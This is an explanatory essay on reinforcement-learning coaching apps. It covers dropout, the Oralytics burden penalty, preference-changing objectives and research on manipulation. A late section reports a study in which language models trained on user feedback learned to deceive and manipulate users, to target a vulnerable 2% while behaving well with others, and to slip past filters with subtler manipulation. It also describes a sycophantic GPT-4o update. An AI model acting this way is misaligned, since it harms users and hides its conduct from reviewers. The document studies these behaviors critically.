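The future value depends on how long users stay. Suppose the rest of the app earns 0.15 a day and 1% of users leave each day. The average user then stays 100 days, so the future value is 15. Sending the message every day would raise the daily reward to 0.25 but add one percentage point to daily dropout, reducing the total to 12.5. If 3% of users left each day anyway, the total would be 5.0 without the message and 6.25 with it. Under this rule, an app that already loses users quickly should send the message more often to those who remain, though a designer might prefer to find out why users are leaving.

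$V$ should include only what the coach adds, since people who delete a walking app don't stop walking. An algorithm that records their missing steps as zeros will overestimate the loss when a user quits and become too cautious. If it leaves out the missing days, dropout carries no penalty, and judging HabitLab's rotation only by the users who stayed has the same problem. A sensor that keeps reporting avoids both errors. Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth brushing, comes with an electric toothbrush that transmits its data automatically, according to *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026).

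The added risk of dropout is hard to estimate because each user can leave only once, so the coach has to use data from other users. Detecting a rise in daily dropout from 1% to 2%, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 2,300 user-days with the message and another 2,300 without it.

A discount factor is a cruder way to allow for dropout. Albers and colleagues chose a factor of 0.85 for their smoking coach partly because an early failure might make users less receptive or cause them to leave. In planning, this works like a 15% chance of losing the user after every session. But the factor is the same for every strategy, so it makes the coach favor early rewards without steering it away from the strategies that cause people to leave.

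### The burden penalty in Oralytics

Every morning and evening for 70 days, the Oralytics algorithm decides whether to send a prompt before the user's usual brushing time. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality $Q_t$ as the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm's reward is $Q_t-C_t$. The burden penalty $C_t$ is zero if the app sends nothing, and otherwise

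$$C_t=\xi_1\,\mathbf 1\{\bar B_t>111\}\,\mathbf 1\{\bar A_t>0.5\}+\xi_2\,\mathbf 1\{\bar A_t>0.8\}$$

Here $\bar B_t$ is the user's average brushing quality over the past 14 decision points, and $\bar A_t$ is the share of those points at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent points. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well, because the team expected them to lose patience sooner, and the second applies to everyone.

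For the trial, the team set $\xi_1$ to 80 and $\xi_2$ to 40. If a user has averaged 120 seconds of brushing and received prompts 60% of the time, another prompt that adds 15 seconds still yields a reward 65 lower than sending nothing. The prompt carries no penalty if the user has averaged 60 seconds at the same rate of prompts.

The penalty, like the delayed-effect estimate in HeartSteps, accounts for the future value lost by sending a message now. The dropout rule is a special case of weighing that loss against the immediate gain. HeartSteps updated its estimate of the loss every night, but Trella and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance because they expected too little data for a full MDP.

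Trella and colleagues had no data on how people respond to prompts, because the participants in their earlier brushing studies had received none. They therefore built simulated users from those brushing records and added assumed effects of prompts. When a user passed the thresholds in the penalty formula, prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect for a week, depending on the simulation. The effect then recovered if the app had sent fewer prompts. Having no penalty gave the worst results in these simulations, and the team planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100. But the simulated users tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about whether real users would benefit from it.

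A pilot with nine people then suggested the opposite, since those who had recently received more prompts brushed longer. But the pilot data also implied that prompts reduced brushing, which the team considered nonsensical, so they lowered the penalties instead of removing them.

In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report on the trial itself, which enrolled 79 people and yielded usable data from 72. They applied the resampling check from the HeartSteps trial to 16 situations, each time simulating users for whom prompts made no difference in that situation. The algorithm had learned to favor prompts in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had learned that prompts were not worthwhile in the morning for people who had brushed almost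 ideally, received more prompts and opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

The first two situations differ in four ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of recent prompts. The algorithm's estimates also include the burden penalty, so a prompt that isn't worthwhile by this measure might still improve brushing. Because every participant had the same penalty, the trial can't show whether it helped.

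Trella and colleagues judged their settings by brushing quality alone, so the penalty reflects annoyance only if it makes later brushing worse. If a prompt irritates people without changing how they brush, the best penalty by this standard is zero.

### Strategies that work but do harm

Albers and colleagues suggest that it may be unethical to choose a strategy that gets people to put more effort into an activity but lowers their self-efficacy.

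Including self-efficacy in the coach's state is not enough to prevent this, because confidence still affects the reward only through the effort it produces. Suppose a message that makes the user feel guilty raises the immediate reward by 0.20 but lowers the chance that the user feels confident next time by 0.10. If confidence is worth 1.5 in later reward, the expected loss is 0.15, which is less than the gain, so the coach sends the message. In the last session there is no later reward to lose, so the coach sends the message for any immediate gain.

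A designer could stop this message by subtracting a further 0.10 for lowering confidence, but that penalty would not stop a message that did the same damage for a gain of 0.30. Zhao makes this point about medical treatment, warning that an algorithm can trade away a firm exclusion if the designer expresses it only as a large negative reward. Zhao adds that a limit on average harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. A coach could meet such a limit by raising most users' confidence while badly damaging a few users' confidence.

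Albers and colleagues propose constraining the coach's choices with a separate policy learned from examples of ethical behavior or from experts' preferences, but they did not test this. Experts might, for example, rule out guilt for users who already doubt themselves, and the coach would then choose the most effective remaining strategy. A constraint based on measured self-efficacy would need a lot of data, since detecting a fall in the share of confident users from 60% to 50% takes about 385 responses to each of the two messages compared. Expert judgments are available from the first day, but experts may overlook harms that appear only after many messages.

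### When the message changes what the person wants

A constraint on self-efficacy works because almost everyone agrees that losing it is bad. A change in what a person wants is harder to judge. If a coaching app is rewarded for the share of planned workouts the user completes, it can raise that share by persuading the user to plan fewer. The user may end up content with the easier plan, even though they would have objected to it when they installed the app.

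Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the outside situation $s$ and the person, with transition probabilities

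$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same event can then be good by the person's old preferences and bad by the new ones. Adding $\theta$ to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't solve this, because the designer still has to decide whose evaluation counts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The original Bob rates this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further round at +100. Over $H$ rounds, the ratings he gives at the time add up to $100(H-2)$, so a system that maximizes this sum will convert him if the run lasts more than two rounds.

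| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | It can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | It rules out helping people improve on those preferences, and unwanted influence can still pay |
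| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Some influence pays immediately, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often only inaction is allowed |

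Clicks and daily ratings are real-time rewards. Basing the reward on a person's initial preferences seems safer but can still harm them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one after he has come to hate it. The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences a person would have had without the system, and Carroll and other colleagues used a similar objective for recommender systems in 2022. It fails here too, because without the system Derek would never have tried poetry and would still want to be a poet.

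The most cautious of the eight, ParetoUD, requires the system to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ by preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for one set of preferences without making another worse off. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to everything else.

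These results complicate the case for planning ahead, because a coach that plans ahead can also learn to change the user to increase later reward. For a simple class of DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues proved that a system with a long enough horizon will always change a person's preferences if the average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. A short horizon also causes problems, because clickbait raises immediate reward while eroding users' trust, and only a system with a longer horizon accounts for that loss.

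HeartSteps suggests a compromise in which the planning model tracks only recent prompts. The algorithm can then plan around fatigue but cannot plan to change the user's goals, though it might still change them by accident.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible set of preferences and how actions change them, which no coach's designer does. But for a coach, doing nothing clearly means sending no messages, so a trial group that receives none would show how people's goals develop without the coach.

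### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the user's approval as a reward. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback.

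This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and target these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model that can adapt to each user loses no reward from the other 98% by manipulating the vulnerable 2%. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

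Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic responses during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such behavior. But a milder version of the problem occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

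A contextual bandit that chooses among a few vetted messages has much less room to manipulate than a language model that writes its own. It can still learn to target people, for instance by sending guilt-inducing messages mainly to discouraged users if those users respond to them most strongly. A designer should therefore check which strategies each group of users receives, as well as the averages across all users. When a language model writes the messages, someone also has to check the texts, because the label "social comparison" covers both a friendly remark and a humiliating one.

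### Fatigue or unwillingness

Most methods described so far treat a fading response as a technical obstacle. A smoker who wants to quit may stop noticing appeals to experts but still want to quit just as much. Resting or replacing the appeal then helps the smoker reach a goal they chose.

A person's response to a repeated message can fade because they are tired of the message or because they no longer want to be persuaded. A recovering bandit doesn't distinguish the two cases. It rests the message and tries again when it predicts a better response. If the person no longer wants to be persuaded, this amounts to waiting for their resistance to wear off. Switching strategies can be worse, because the system keeps looking for an argument the person hasn't yet learned to ignore.

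It is not always clear which of a user's wishes the coach should respect. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to forget that and order fast food, the assistant must choose between respecting the plan she made in advance and respecting what she wants now. Someone who installs a coach to overcome their own reluctance is in a similar position, and a coach that gave up at the first sign of reluctance would be little use to them.

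The case for continuing to send messages is strongest when the user chose the goal and can easily withdraw from it, and much weaker when the goal is the sender's. The players in CyberAgent's test had stopped playing the advertised games, and nothing suggests that they had asked for help returning to them.

A user's behavior gives some clues about why a message has lost its effect. If the response returns after a break, fatigue is a likely cause, although an unwilling person may also give in again to renewed pressure. If the user keeps brushing well without prompts, the response may have faded because the prompts are no longer needed. Muting or deleting the app is a clearer refusal than ignoring a message.

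A coach can also ask every few weeks whether the user still wants the messages, and stop if the answer is no, even if it predicts a gain from continuing. The schedule and wording of the question should be fixed, because an algorithm that could choose them might learn to ask in ways that make a yes more likely.
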